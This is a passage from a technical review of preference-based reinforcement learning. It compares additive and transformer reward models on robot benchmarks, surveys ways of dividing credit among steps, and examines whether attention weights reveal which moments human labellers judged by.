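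Hopper-medium-replay again has a large effect on the locomotion average. With CQL, the transformer scored 53 on it and the additive model scored 2, which accounts for the transformer's whole lead in that average. With IQL, the transformer scored 23 and the additive model scored 87, which accounts for the transformer's whole deficit. The human labels were the same in both cases, so the reversal cannot be due to how people judged the clips.

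Tu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, also used the Uni-RLHF labels and got better and steadier results from an additive reward than from a transformer on the medium-replay datasets. They found a possible cause when they plotted both rewards over one 712-step Hopper episode. The additive reward followed the robot's jumps, landings and final fall, while the transformer's reward barely responded to them and repeated a 200-step cycle for the first 600 steps.

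The labelled segments were 200 steps long, but an episode can last 1,000. A transformer applied to a whole episode has to process positions that were absent from its training data. Cutting the episode into 200-step pieces avoids this, but the reward calculation then restarts with each piece. The sliding window used by Kim and colleagues avoids these restarts. A transformer could therefore predict people's choices between segments well and still give an agent poor rewards.

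The policy learner matters too. Tu and colleagues averaged 83 on the nine locomotion datasets using an additive reward with a new learning algorithm and different reward scaling. The additive model with IQL averaged 73 on the same labels. That ten-point gain is larger than most gaps between the additive model and the transformer in the table.

### Newer transformers and an unstable baseline

PrefMMT, the transformer with separate streams for states and actions, did better than the additive model in every domain Zhao and colleagues tested. They used 100 human labels per task, taking those for AntMaze and locomotion from Kim and colleagues and collecting new ones for manipulation.

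| | Additive | LSTM | Preference Transformer | PrefMMT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze | 17 | 9 | 41 | 56 |
| Locomotion | 69 | 67 | 83 | 88 |
| Manipulation | 63 | 62 | 62 | 73 |

The LSTM also takes the history as input, but it did worse than the additive model in all three domains. Access to history is therefore not enough to raise the policy score, and some of PrefMMT's advantage may come from other features of its design.

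The PrefMoE experiments of 2026 also compared PrefMMT with the additive model, using crowd labels from Uni-RLHF for AntMaze and locomotion. PrefMMT averaged 49 on AntMaze, 77 on locomotion and 73 on manipulation, against 26, 61 and 63 for the additive model. This is not an independent replication, since much the same group developed PrefMMT and PrefMoE, and several of the manipulation scores match the earlier ones to the nearest decimal place.

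The additive baseline also looks weak. In one large maze it scored 6, compared with 37 for PrefMMT. Yuan and colleagues explain in the PrefMoE paper that a model without history cannot represent where the robot is heading or how efficiently it is crossing the maze, however clean the labels are. Yet the additive model in Uni-RLHF scored 50 on that maze with labels from the same source and the same offline algorithm, so the later baseline's low score was not due to an inherent limit of additive models.

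Differences of this size between implementations are common. The next table shows the results for hopper-medium-replay, all with IQL.

| | Human labels | Additive | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 500, by the researchers | 12 | 85 |
| Hejna and Sadigh | The same 500 | 70 | – |
| Zhao and colleagues | 100, from Kim and colleagues | 30 | 69 (Preference Transformer), 84 (PrefMMT) |
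| Yuan and colleagues, Uni-RLHF | Crowdworkers | 87 | 23 |
| Yuan and colleagues, PrefMoE | Crowdworkers, from Uni-RLHF | 28 | 79 (PrefMMT) |

The additive model's score ranges from 12 to 87. Even agents trained on the true task reward, with no preference model, scored from 58 to 97 in these papers. Policy scores vary too much to show which model describes people better.

### The missing accuracy figures

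Zhao and colleagues made one check on unseen human labels. For the four tasks on which another model had beaten PrefMMT's policy score, they collected 50 new pairs and compared each model's predictions with the human choices. PrefMMT's predictions correlated more closely with the choices on all four tasks. On three of them, the other model was the Preference Transformer, which is also history-dependent.

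The comparison included the additive model only on the window-closing task. There it had a slightly better policy score than PrefMMT, 75 against 74, but PrefMMT predicted the human labels better. The example illustrates how the two measures can disagree, but it is small. With 50 pairs, a measured accuracy of 75% has a margin of error of about 12 points either way. The labels are also coded oddly, with 1 for the first clip, 0 for the second and −1 for indecision. If the correlations used these numbers, indecision counted as further from choosing the first clip than from choosing the second.

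No published study seems to directly compare the held-out accuracy of additive and history-dependent models on a large set of human labels. Knox and colleagues compared predictions on held-out human labels, but they tested summed reward against the regret formula, not against a network that learns from history. The PrefMoE experiments set aside 10% of the labels to decide which version of each reward model to keep. Those labels could have been used to compare accuracy, but the published results are policy scores. Tu and colleagues stopped training their additive model once it got more than 96.8% of its training labels right, but a flexible network can do that by memorising labels, so the figure is weak evidence of accuracy on new ones.

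### Network size and labelling instructions

Even if a history-dependent model had a clear lead in held-out accuracy, researchers would need to check whether the lead came from its larger network. A larger network might predict labels better because it represents posture or speed more precisely, without using the past. Hejna and Sadigh list the number of adjustable parameters in each complete method. Subtracting the networks that all the methods share leaves about 70,000 for the additive reward, 230,000 for the LSTM and 2.7 million for the Preference Transformer.

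A large network can also do worse when there are few labels, because it may learn the labellers' mistakes. In the PrefMoE experiments, reversing a further 30% of the labels lowered PrefMMT's average locomotion score from 77 to 57. An additive model that filtered out suspicious labels fell only from 67 to 60, leaving it ahead of PrefMMT. Training time matters for small networks too, since Hejna and Sadigh found that training an additive reward for too long or too short a time produced worse agents.

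The labels partly reflect what the labellers were told. Kim and colleagues told them to mark down an AntMaze segment if the robot had fallen or was moving away from the goal, even if it was closer to the goal than the robot in the other segment. For Hopper, they were to mark down a segment for an unsteady landing, even if the robot had travelled further. Distance was to decide the label only when the two robots were otherwise almost tied.

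These instructions name the critical events in advance and rank them above progress. If a model trained on the labels responds strongly to falls, it may have learned the instructions rather than how people judge clips without them. The rule is also not quite additive, because even a brief fall is supposed to outweigh any distance travelled. An additive model can still come close by heavily penalizing a fallen posture, which is visible in the current state. It also needs no memory to detect the direction of travel, which can be determined from the robot's position and velocity.

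Uni-RLHF also guided its crowdworkers with five examples that the researchers had labelled and explained, and it discarded labels from work that agreed too little with a set of expert answers. In a test on one driving task, these measures raised agreement with the experts to 98%. They made the labels more consistent but also drew them toward the researchers' own criteria.

### An experiment that could settle the question

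The most direct test needs no reward model. A simulator can save a robot's exact state, so researchers could record two first halves of a clip that end in the same state and two second halves that start from it. For example, the robot might stumble or walk steadily in the first half, then walk on or fall in the second. Joining each first half to each second half gives four clips of equal length.

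People would then compare the steady start with the stumbling start twice, once when both robots keep walking and once when both fall. As in the key task, the shared second half cancels out, so the additive model predicts the same split of choices in both cases. This holds for any additive model in which the difference between the two scores determines the choice, including Bradley-Terry.

If 75% of people preferred the steady start when both robots walked on, but only 60% did when both fell, the additive model would be wrong about these clips. With about 150 labels for each comparison, researchers would detect a difference of that size four times out of five. They would need many sets of clips to show that the result generalizes. They could also test for particular rules, such as judging a clip by its worst moment. Someone who follows that rule should stop caring about the stumble once both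 robots fall.

A larger experiment could then measure how much the additive model loses on ordinary clips:

1. Recruit labellers who did not build the models. Ask half of them simply which robot did better, and give the other half instructions like those of Kim and colleagues. The difference between the groups would show how far the instructions create the effect.
2. Show clips with the same starting point, goal and obstacles, and ask for a reason with each choice, as in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). That work still adds up step rewards, but its reasons would help to identify choices that turned on a single event.
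3. Train the same transformer twice, with equal effort spent on tuning. In one version, block each step from reading any other step, remove the information about position, and give all steps equal weight. This version is an additive model of almost the same size, so a difference between the two could not be put down to a larger network.
4. Test both versions on people and recordings that played no part in training. Have several people label each test pair, because their disagreements limit how accurate any model can be. If 85% of people choose the same clip in a typical pair, no model can predict individual choices with more than about 85% accuracy.
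5. Repeat the training with scripted additive labels for the same pairs, adding errors about as often as people disagree. The version with history should have no advantage here. If it does, researchers should compare that advantage with the one on human labels.

The test set would have to be much larger than 50 pairs. If the two versions make different predictions for 15% of pairs, the test needs about 1,300 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference in accuracy. Uni-RLHF provides 2,000 pairs for each locomotion task, so labelling 1,300 is feasible.

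## Dividing one label's credit unequally among the steps

A preference predictor can have high held-out accuracy and still give an agent poor step rewards, because a label constrains only the difference between two segment scores. Suppose a person compares two clips of a robot arm trying to open a drawer. In the preferred clip, the arm reaches for the handle, grasps it and pulls the drawer open. In the other, it reaches and misses. If the fitted model scores the preferred clip 2 points higher, those points could come entirely from the grasp, entirely from the pull, or equally from both. All three versions fit the label, but they would score a new clip differently if the arm grasped the handle and didn't pull. An agent trained on the version that credits only the grasp may learn to hold the handle without opening the drawer.

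*Credit assignment* is the problem of deciding which steps deserve credit for a result. One approach, *credit redistribution*, divides the score of a whole segment among its steps.

With enough labels, much of the problem goes away. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) explains that unlimited comparisons of fully observed trajectories determine the best policy, provided people choose as the Bradley-Terry formula assumes. The step rewards can still vary, but only harmlessly. For example, a reward could add a point when the arm grasps the handle and take it away when the arm lets go or the episode ends. Skalse and colleagues analyse changes of this kind, called *potential shaping*, which turn a step reward r into

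$$r' = r + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where s′ is the next state and Φ is any function of the state that is zero once the episode has ended. Without discounting, the added terms sum to −Φ(s) for the starting state. If all trajectories start in the same state, every comparison therefore comes out as before, and so does the choice of best policy.

A few hundred labels leave much more room for error. Longer clips also make it harder to tell which steps mattered. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) used comparisons of whole trajectories and suggests that the difficulty of assigning credit within them explains some of the noise in its results.

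### Three reasons to weight the steps

Researchers use similar formulas for three purposes: to describe how a person weighed the moments of a clip, to find the steps that caused success, and to give the policy a reward that is easier to learn from. In the drawer example, the important step could differ for each purpose. The viewer may have decided when the drawer slid open, but the grasp made the opening possible. A reward that rises as the gripper approaches the handle could speed up training, even if the viewer paid no attention to the approach. This is another reason policy scores are weak evidence about how people judge clips.

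### Return decomposition

The idea of dividing up a trajectory's score comes from work on delayed rewards, where the score is known but arrives only at the end. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) trains an LSTM to predict the final return at every step and rewards each step by the change in that prediction. If the predictions in a successful run of the key task are 0.1, 0.6, 0.6 and 1, starting from 0, the rewards are 0.1, 0.5, 0 and 0.4. Picking up the key raises the prediction most, so that step gets the most credit.

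Early and colleagues trained a network to predict the return only from complete trajectories, and the step rewards they got from it were inaccurate. RUDDER also trains its network's predictions at intermediate steps. Even so, a change in prediction shows what a step indicates about the outcome, which may differ from what the step caused. *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026), which uses RUDDER as a baseline, describes its rewards as a statistical approximation of the causal structure.

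Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that redistribution leaves the best policies unchanged, because every episode keeps its original total reward. To keep this total the same, an extra reward at the end makes up for any error in the predictions. On 52 Atari games, adding RUDDER to a standard algorithm gave higher final scores in 29 games and lower ones in 23. It helped most when rewards came long after the actions that earned them. In Bowling, for example, it moved the reward from the end of the episode to the actions that steered the ball.

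The guarantee doesn't hold in preference learning, where nobody knows the true total. A reward network that scores each step separately also can't move credit within one clip without changing the scores of other clips that contain similar steps.

### Hindsight PRIOR

Verma and Metcalf (2024), in *Hindsight Priors for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*, adapt redistribution to preference labels. Their method, Hindsight PRIOR, gets its weights from a *world model*, a network that predicts what happens next in the environment. They assume that the steps most useful for predicting the rest of a clip also summarise it best, and that people attend to these steps when they judge the clip.

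The world model is a transformer trained on the agent's own experience. The reward model is an ordinary network that reads one state and action at a time. Each time the program updates the reward model, it does the following:

1. It feeds a labelled segment into the world model, which predicts the state that comes after it.
2. It reads how much attention this prediction gave to each earlier state and action, and averages over the layers of the transformer. The result is a weight α<sub>t</sub> for each step, and the weights sum to 1.
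3. It adds up the current step rewards to get the segment's predicted return Ĝ.
4. It multiplies Ĝ by each weight to get a target for that step's reward.
5. It trains the reward model to fit the labels and to bring its step rewards closer to the targets.

The loss has one part for each goal in the last step:

$$\text{loss} = \text{cross-entropy loss} + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\big(\hat r_t - \alpha_t \hat G\big)^2$$

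The constant λ puts the two parts on a similar scale. Suppose the reward model currently gives every step of a four-step drawer clip a reward of 1, and the world model attends mostly to the grasp:

| | Reach | Grasp | Pull | Let go | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current reward | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Attention weight | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Target reward | 0.4 | 2.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 4 |
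| Squared difference | 0.36 | 1.96 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 2.72 |

The extra loss is 2.72 / 4 = 0.68, before multiplying by λ. If the reward model matched the targets exactly, the segment would still score 4, so the predicted probability that it is preferred to any other segment would stay the same. The extra loss thus selects among step rewards that fit the label equally well. Kim and colleagues instead use their weights to compute the segment's score, so the weights change the predicted preference.

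Because the weights are all positive, however, every target in a segment has the same sign as the segment's total reward. The stumbling robot from earlier has step rewards of 3, −3 and 1, which add up to 1. If the stumble has a weight of 0.6, its target is +0.6, so the extra loss pushes the reward for stumbling up from −3. Labels on other segments can counteract this, but the method works best when a segment is good or bad throughout.

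### What the gains show

Verma and Metcalf tested Hindsight PRIOR on six robot-arm tasks from the MetaWorld benchmark and three walking and running tasks from DeepMind Control. They divided each agent's performance by that of an agent trained on the true reward and averaged the result over training, so faster learning also raises the score. On MetaWorld, Hindsight PRIOR scored 0.66 and PEBBLE, the additive method it builds on, scored 0.56. On DeepMind Control, the scores were 0.59 and 0.48. The DeepMind Control gain came from two of the three tasks. On the other, the four-legged walker, PEBBLE scored 0.66 and Hindsight PRIOR 0.65.

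In one control, the program divided the return equally among the steps, and the agent did about as well as with PEBBLE, or slightly better. The gain therefore depends on unequal weights and not just on an extra loss that ties the step rewards together. In another control, the reward network learned about the environment's dynamics without any redistribution, which helped, but less than the full method.

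Verma and Metcalf also made λ so large that the preference labels had almost no influence, and the agent learned nothing useful. This is unsurprising given the formula, because setting every step reward to zero makes every target zero and so minimizes the extra loss. The attention weights indicate how to divide a segment's score among its steps, but not which segment should score higher.

An additive scripted labeller produced all the labels, so the gains are not direct evidence of how people weigh moments. They suggest that the world model attended to steps where the task reward was large, which helped the reward model identify those steps with fewer labels. Verma and Metcalf acknowledge that what a world model weights heavily may not matter to a given person.

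### Weights from an expert's demonstration

An example of the task done well is another possible source of weights. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compare every step of a labelled segment with the steps of an expert demonstration. They measure the distance d<sub>t</sub> to the most similar expert step and convert the distances into weights with a softmax:

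$$w_t = \frac{e^{-d_t/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{H} e^{-d_k/\tau}}, \qquad G(\sigma) = \sum_{t=1}^{H} w_t\,\hat r(s_t, a_t)$$

The setting τ controls how unequal the weights are. If four steps have distances of 0.2, 0.5, 1.5 and 2, and τ is 0.7, the weights are about 0.53, 0.35, 0.08 and 0.04. These weights enter the Bradley-Terry formula through the score G, so the method needs no extra loss.

Gao and colleagues wanted to fix a fault they saw in additive rewards. In a task where the robot closes a box, the additive model gave nearly the same reward to every step of a segment, although the true reward varied widely. They argue that the cross-entropy loss stops separating two segments once the preferred one is ahead. In fact the loss continues to separate them, but its gradient weakens as the lead grows. At a lead of 3 points, the gradient is less than a tenth as strong as at a tie, so further training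 does little to sharpen the differences between steps.

On eight MetaWorld tasks with 200 scripted labels each, the average success rate was 69% with these weights, 42% with the additive model and 39% with the Preference Transformer. Part of the advantage could come from the demonstration, which the other two methods did not have. However, three other methods used the same demonstration in different ways, and the best of them, which generated extra preference pairs from it, averaged only 45%.

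Gao and colleagues also tried their weights with Hindsight PRIOR's extra loss. On three tasks with 200 labels, average success was 36%, compared with 61% when they put the weights into the score. They attribute the difference to a conflict between the two parts of the loss. The positive targets described above would produce such a conflict in segments that mix good and bad steps. The comparison tests only Hindsight PRIOR's loss, because the weights came from distances to an expert instead of the world model's attention.

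In a small experiment with 200 human labels per task, Gao and colleagues' method succeeded 56% of the time at closing a box and 70% at sweeping an object into a hole, compared with 19% and 39% for the Preference Transformer. They suggest that a few key states drive people's preferences and that their method finds them. The experiment cannot establish this, because the weights come entirely from the demonstration and would be the same whoever labelled the clips. It also did not include an additive model for comparison.

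A step's similarity to expert behavior may be a poor guide to what a viewer notices. If a robot drops a jar, the drop doesn't resemble anything in a successful demonstration, so it gets almost no weight, even if it was the reason for the viewer's label. The weights more plausibly identify steps that lead to success.

### Weights learned from the labels

Zhang and Kashima (2023), in *Learning state importance for preference-based reinforcement learning*, learn the weights from the preference labels themselves. One network turns each state into a list of numbers e(s), and another gives it a weight w(s). With a learned vector θ, a segment's score is

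$$G(\sigma) = \sum_{t=1}^{H} w(s_t)\,\theta^{\top} e(s_t)$$

The training loss penalises the size of the weights, which pushes most of them toward zero, and also penalises differences between the weights of neighbouring steps. Together, these penalties encode the assumption that only a few short stretches of a clip matter. The program increases both penalties gradually because applying them at full strength from the start drove almost all the weights to zero.

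A state's weight w(s) is the same in every clip here, so w(s)θ<sup>⊤</sup>e(s) is an ordinary Markovian step reward and the model is still additive. The weights affect which additive reward the training finds, but they are not fully determined. Halving every w(s) and doubling every e(s) would leave all predictions unchanged, so the weights can at most rank states by importance.

To test the ranking, Zhang and Kashima removed the highest-weighted steps from expert recordings of four simulated walking robots and trained a program to imitate the rest. On three of the robots, removing 10% of the steps this way sharply reduced performance, while removing 40% at random had almost no effect. This is evidence that the weights identify steps an agent needs to succeed. But neighbouring and similar states tend to get similar weights, so performance may instead have dropped because the method removed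 an entire phase of the stride, whereas random removal leaves examples of every phase.

They also inspected the highest-weighted state in each of 60 clips from BeamRider, a game in which the player shoots at enemy spacecraft. About 75% looked important, such as moments when enemies approached or the player's ship blew up. Another 8% showed only a flickering screen. The screen also flickers when a ship explodes, so the model had probably given credit to the flicker as well as the explosion.

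The labels were again synthetic, drawn from the Bradley-Terry formula using the true reward of the game or benchmark. Agents trained on the learned rewards beat those trained with the standard additive model on 9 of 17 datasets. Zhang and Kashima think the method may do worse when rewards arrive at nearly every step, because few steps are then unimportant.

### Whether to credit single steps at all

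Taranovic and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the same ambiguity. They argue that if labels cannot determine the value of single steps, the policy should not rely on those values, so PAWS weights every action by the advantage of its whole segment.

The disagreement is about whether equal weights or wrongly assigned weights do more harm. Suppose three actions have true advantages of 3, 3 and −4, which sum to 2. With λ = 1, PAWS gives each action a weight of e<sup>2</sup>, or about 7.4, so the policy imitates the third action, a mistake, as strongly as the two good ones. Correct single-step weights would be about 20, 20 and 0.02. But a model that assigned the actions advantages of −4, 3 and 3 would fit a label on this segment equally well, and the policy would then almost ignore the first action and imitate the mistake with a weight of 20.

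In experiments by Taranovic and colleagues, single-step credit did worse than whole-segment training, and the gap grew with the length of the labelled segments. Success fell most steeply as segments lengthened from one step, where the two approaches are identical, to about 16 steps. The researchers also compared each trained policy's ranking of segments with that of the expert policy that had supplied the labels. The rank correlation was 0.22 with whole-segment training and 0.05 with single-step training, so neither policy reproduced the expert's ranking well.

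In a test with human labels, ten people outside the research team each compared 50 pairs of clips for two tasks. On door opening, PAWS with a simple network succeeded 86% of the time, compared with 77% for the Preference Transformer and 64% for an offline method that uses single-step advantages. On button pressing, the success rates were 56%, 55% and 53%, too close to tell which method is better.

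These results are evidence against assigning credit to single steps from labels alone. Taranovic and colleagues did not test credit from a world model or a demonstration, so those methods may still work. The recordings also favoured PAWS, because segments were usually good or bad throughout. A fair test would use clips that contain both competent behaviour and mistakes, and would compare PAWS with the weights of Gao and colleagues as well as with ordinary step rewards.

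### Asking people for their reasons

People can also supply some of the missing information directly. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) attach a short reason to each label. In their example, a robot should pick up the larger of two boxes. If the larger box is red in every comparison, the labels alone don't show whether the preference is for size or for red. Adding the reason "because the box is larger" resolves the ambiguity.

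A language model turns the reason into a vector ψ, and another network turns the trajectory into a vector φ of the same length. The method splits φ into a part that points along ψ and a remainder:

$$\phi_{\parallel} = \frac{\phi^{\top}\psi}{\lVert\psi\rVert^2}\,\psi, \qquad \phi_{\perp} = \phi - \phi_{\parallel}$$

Suppose two numbers describe a trajectory, the size of the chosen box and its redness, and the vector ψ for the reason is (1, 0). The trajectory (3, 4) then splits into (3, 0), the part along the reason, and (0, 4), the remainder. Training requires the part along the reason to explain the preference. One version also penalises any difference between the two trajectories' scores on the remainder, so the network learns not to base the preference on colour.

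Hwang and colleagues tested this on simulated cubes whose colours they swapped after training. When they trained on two tasks together, accuracy on the swapped pairs rose from 60% to 82% for picking up the larger cube, and from 82% to 94% for placing it. A program wrote both the labels and the reasons, so the experiment shows that correct reasons can help but doesn't test whether people would give correct reasons.

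*Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* trained a reward network to predict people's reasons as well as their preferences. The labels for 350 pairs of clips of a robot driving off-road included reason tags such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path". The researchers also tried penalizing step rewards that are large or change abruptly. They then multiplied the learned reward by 0.1 or 0.2 and added it to a hand-written task reward. Three annotators chose between matched pairs of the resulting trajectories without knowing which policy had produced which.

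| Reward model trained on | Success, multiplier 0.1 | Success, multiplier 0.2 | Annotators' approval, 0.1 | Annotators' approval, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 67% | 65% | 33% | 23% |
| Labels and reasons | 73% | 68% | 65% | 67% |
| Labels and penalty | 75% | 82% | 68% | 82% |
| Labels, reasons and penalty | 78% | 73% | 67% | 80% |

Reasons helped more than labels alone, but the penalty helped at least as much and required no extra work from the labellers. The penalty favours spreading credit smoothly over the clip, which is nearly the opposite of concentrating it on a few steps. Smooth credit may suit driving better than opening a drawer, because clearance and progress matter throughout a drive.

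Both methods use reasons to identify which features of a trajectory mattered, such as size or clearance, but not when they mattered. A program could also use a reason like "it hit the rock" to locate the collision in the clip and give those steps more of the credit.

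## Whether attention weights show which moments people judged by

The importance weights of the Preference Transformer might show when the decisive moment of a clip came, without anyone having to ask the labeller. Kim and colleagues conclude from their experiments that the layer that produces these weights captures the events critical to people's decisions. That conclusion needs three premises:

1. The model predicts people's choices.
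2. Its weights drive its predictions.
3. A model that predicts a person's choices uses the moments that the person used.

If all three are true, the weights reveal the moments people judged by.

The published comparisons mostly report policy scores instead of held-out accuracy, so most of the evidence that the model predicts people's choices is indirect. Even if a model gets 80% of labels right, its weights are unlikely to show why people chose as they did in the other 20%.

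The claim that people judged by the moments the model weights most is harder to defend. Suppose an ant robot flips over at step 40 and lies on its back until step 100. A viewer makes up their mind at the flip, but a network can predict the choice equally well from the last step, where the robot is still upside down. Similarly, Zhang and Kashima's model probably confused the flickering screen in BeamRider with explosions. Enough varied labels would include clips where one such cue appears without the other, so the model would have to learn which one people use. A few hundred labels may cover very few of these clips.

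A judgment may also have no decisive moment. Someone who prefers the faster of two robots is comparing whole clips, but the softmax still divides the weight among the steps.

### Two clips of an ant robot

As evidence, Kim and colleagues plot the weights over time for two segments from one of the large mazes. In one, the robot succeeds, and the weight spikes as it turns right toward the goal. In the other, the robot struggles to get out of a corner and flips over, and the weight spikes at the flip. The step reward instead rises as the robot gets closer to the goal and falls when it flips. The researchers also made videos in which a brighter rim marks a higher weight, and they judged the weights to be well aligned with human intent.

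These examples show that the weights can spike at important events, but not how often they do. Suppose turns, stumbles and other notable events take up 30 of the 100 steps in a typical clip. A spike at a random step would land on a notable event 30% of the time. If 20 clips each had one random spike, the chance that at least two would land on notable events and look like convincing examples is above 99%. Anyone who looks at the spike first and then asks what the robot was doing will find matches even more easily.

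A fair count would use randomly chosen clips, and people would mark the important events before seeing any attention weights. Researchers could then compare the share of spikes that fall on marked events with the share of random steps that do.

As a second baseline, researchers could train the same network on randomly shuffled labels to test whether the spikes depend on people's choices. They might not, because the robot's movement changes most abruptly during flips and turns, and a network might respond to abrupt changes whatever the labels were. If the weights still spiked at flips, the spikes in the original examples would be poor evidence about human judgment. Even spikes that did depend on the labels might only reflect the labelling instructions, which singled out falls.

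### What a weight contributes to the score

Each weight multiplies a step reward, so a plot of the weights alone doesn't show how much each step contributes to the score. A step with a weight of 0.6 and a reward of 0.05 adds only 0.03, while a step with a weight of 0.1 and a reward of −4 subtracts 0.4.

However, a high weight on a near-zero reward still has an indirect effect, because it leaves less weight for the other steps. The zero point is also arbitrary. The weights sum to 1, so adding 10 to every step reward raises both clips' scores by 10 and changes no prediction. A better measure of a step's influence is how much the score changes without it. If a program removes step t and rescales the other weights so that they sum to 1 again, the difference is

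$$G - G_{-t} = \frac{w_t}{1-w_t}\,(r_t - G)$$

where G<sub>−t</sub> is the score without the step. A step whose reward equals the segment's score has no influence at all, however high its weight. The formula gives these results for the robot that walks well, stumbles and recovers, whose clip scores −0.27:

| | Walks | Stumbles | Recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step reward | 3 | −3 | 1 |
| Importance weight | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
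| Influence on the score | +0.73 | −1.89 | +0.88 |

The stumble has the same weight as the recovery but about twice its influence. Walking has less than half the recovery's weight but almost as much influence.

Even this measure does not show which event mattered. The reward at step 80 is computed from a summary of steps 1 to 80, so a high weight there could reflect something that happened at step 30. The labels also do not determine the weights, so another model could fit the same choices with equal weights at every step.

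### Attention as explanation in language models

Researchers who build language models had already argued about a similar problem. They often explained a network's output by highlighting the words with the highest attention weights. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested this practice on tasks such as deciding whether a film review is positive. Most of the networks it tested used an LSTM to summarize each word together with the words around it, then averaged the summaries, weighted by attention.

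Jain and Wallace first compared the weights with two other measures of a word's importance: how strongly the output reacts to a small change in the word, and how much it changes when the word is removed. On film reviews, the rank correlations were only about 0.37 and 0.30. When the network processed each word separately, the correlation with the first measure rose to about 0.65. They suspect that the LSTM causes the low correlations, because its summary at one word can contain information about all the others. The Preference Transformer also applies its weights to summaries, so it raises the same concern.

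Next, they shuffled the weights among the words, which often barely changed the output even when one word had held a large share of the weight. They also searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that left the prediction nearly the same. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was", but the network predicted a negative review with the same confidence. Changing the weights did change the output for medical records of diabetic patients, probably because a few words determine the diagnosis. A robot's flip may be a similarly clear signal, in which case a spike in attention at a flip is more trustworthy than one during ordinary walking.

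Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had changed the weights separately for each text, independently of the part of the network that computes them. Alternative weights can exist for one text even if no trained network would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a second possible explanation does not make the first one false, and proposed four tests of their own.

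One test replaced the learned weights with equal ones. On a news-sorting task, the F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that weights a network doesn't need cannot explain its output. On the diabetes records, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706, so the learned weights mattered there. Another test measured how much the weights vary when the network is retrained from eight random starting points. They varied considerably for patients without diabetes, which makes it less surprising that Jain and Wallace could find such different alternatives.

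The remaining tests produced the strongest evidence on each side. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained complete networks to copy the original predictions while using different weights, and this often worked. They then gave different sets of weights to a simpler network that reads each word in isolation. If the weights carry information about which words matter, they should improve this network's predictions. The table shows its F1 scores.

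| Source of the weights | Diabetes records | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.40 | 0.86 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.70 | 0.89 |
| Original LSTM | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| Network trained to use different weights | 0.50 | 0.70 |

The original weights helped most on these two tasks, so they were not arbitrary. The alternative weights usually helped much less, although on records of anaemia patients they helped as much as the originals.

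Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish a *plausible* explanation, which makes sense to a person, from a *faithful* one, which correctly describes how the model reached its output. The ant robot's spikes are plausible. But even a faithful explanation would only describe the model, and we would still need separate evidence that people used the same moments.

Later work has narrowed the dispute but not settled it. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried to train networks to use different attention weights on two tasks, question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another, but failed on both. How freely the weights can vary therefore seems to depend on the task. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a modified form of attention whose weights can be uniquely determined. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*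 (2024) found no definitive theoretical support for either side. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) describes a method that multiplies attention weights by a measure of how strongly the output depends on them. Importance weights need to be read together with step rewards for much the same reason.

By 2026, researchers were focusing more on changing attention than on observing it, a shift that *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) describes. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers switched off individual attention units, called heads. The heads with the highest average weights were not necessarily the ones the model needed most. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) still calls the question contested.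 It reports experiments that redistribute 16–24% of the attention in language models to test whether the models' behaviour changes as predicted.

The Preference Transformer is in one way easier to interpret than these language models, because its importance weights multiply the step rewards directly in the last calculation before the score. But nobody seems to have published Wiegreffe and Pinter's tests for it. The simplest would be to retrain the network with every step weighted equally and compare held-out accuracy. PrefMMT has no importance weights and achieved higher policy scores, but this is only a hint of the likely result, because PrefMMT also differs from the Preference Transformer in other ways.

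### What people look at, mark and report

Checking the weights against human judgment requires a record of which moments people used. Several studies have collected something close to this, but no published study seems to have compared such a record with a preference model's importance weights. In a study of text cited by Jain and Wallace, attention weights correlated with the words people considered important, and the correlation was relatively strong when people agreed with each other.

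Gaze is one possible measure of which moments people judged by. Zhang, Walshe and colleagues (2019), in *Atari-HEAD*, recorded the eye movements of four amateur players over 117 hours of 20 Atari games. The game paused at every frame until the player pressed a key, so the data also include how long each decision took. Kim and colleagues cite this work as evidence that players need more time and more eye movements at states that could bring a large reward or penalty. Zhang and colleagues suggest this only "hypothetically", and give two examples from the game Frostbite. A simple decision took one look and 217 milliseconds, while a complicated one took several looks and 1,158 milliseconds.

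Players also have a different task from labellers. A player may pause because the next move is hard to plan, whereas someone comparing clips has no moves to plan. Eye tracking of labellers would be more relevant, but people can look at a moment for a long time because it is confusing and then give it no weight in their choice. Verma and Metcalf's Hindsight PRIOR has a similar problem, since it assumes that people attend to the steps that help a world model make predictions.

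Annotators can also mark the moments directly. For Uni-RLHF, Yuan and colleagues had crowdworkers watch an agent move through a two-dimensional maze and mark the key frames. They then trained a network to predict the nearest key state and gave that state to the policy as a subgoal. The policy's average score over three runs rose from 60 to 132 in a medium-sized maze and from 97 to 151 in a large one.

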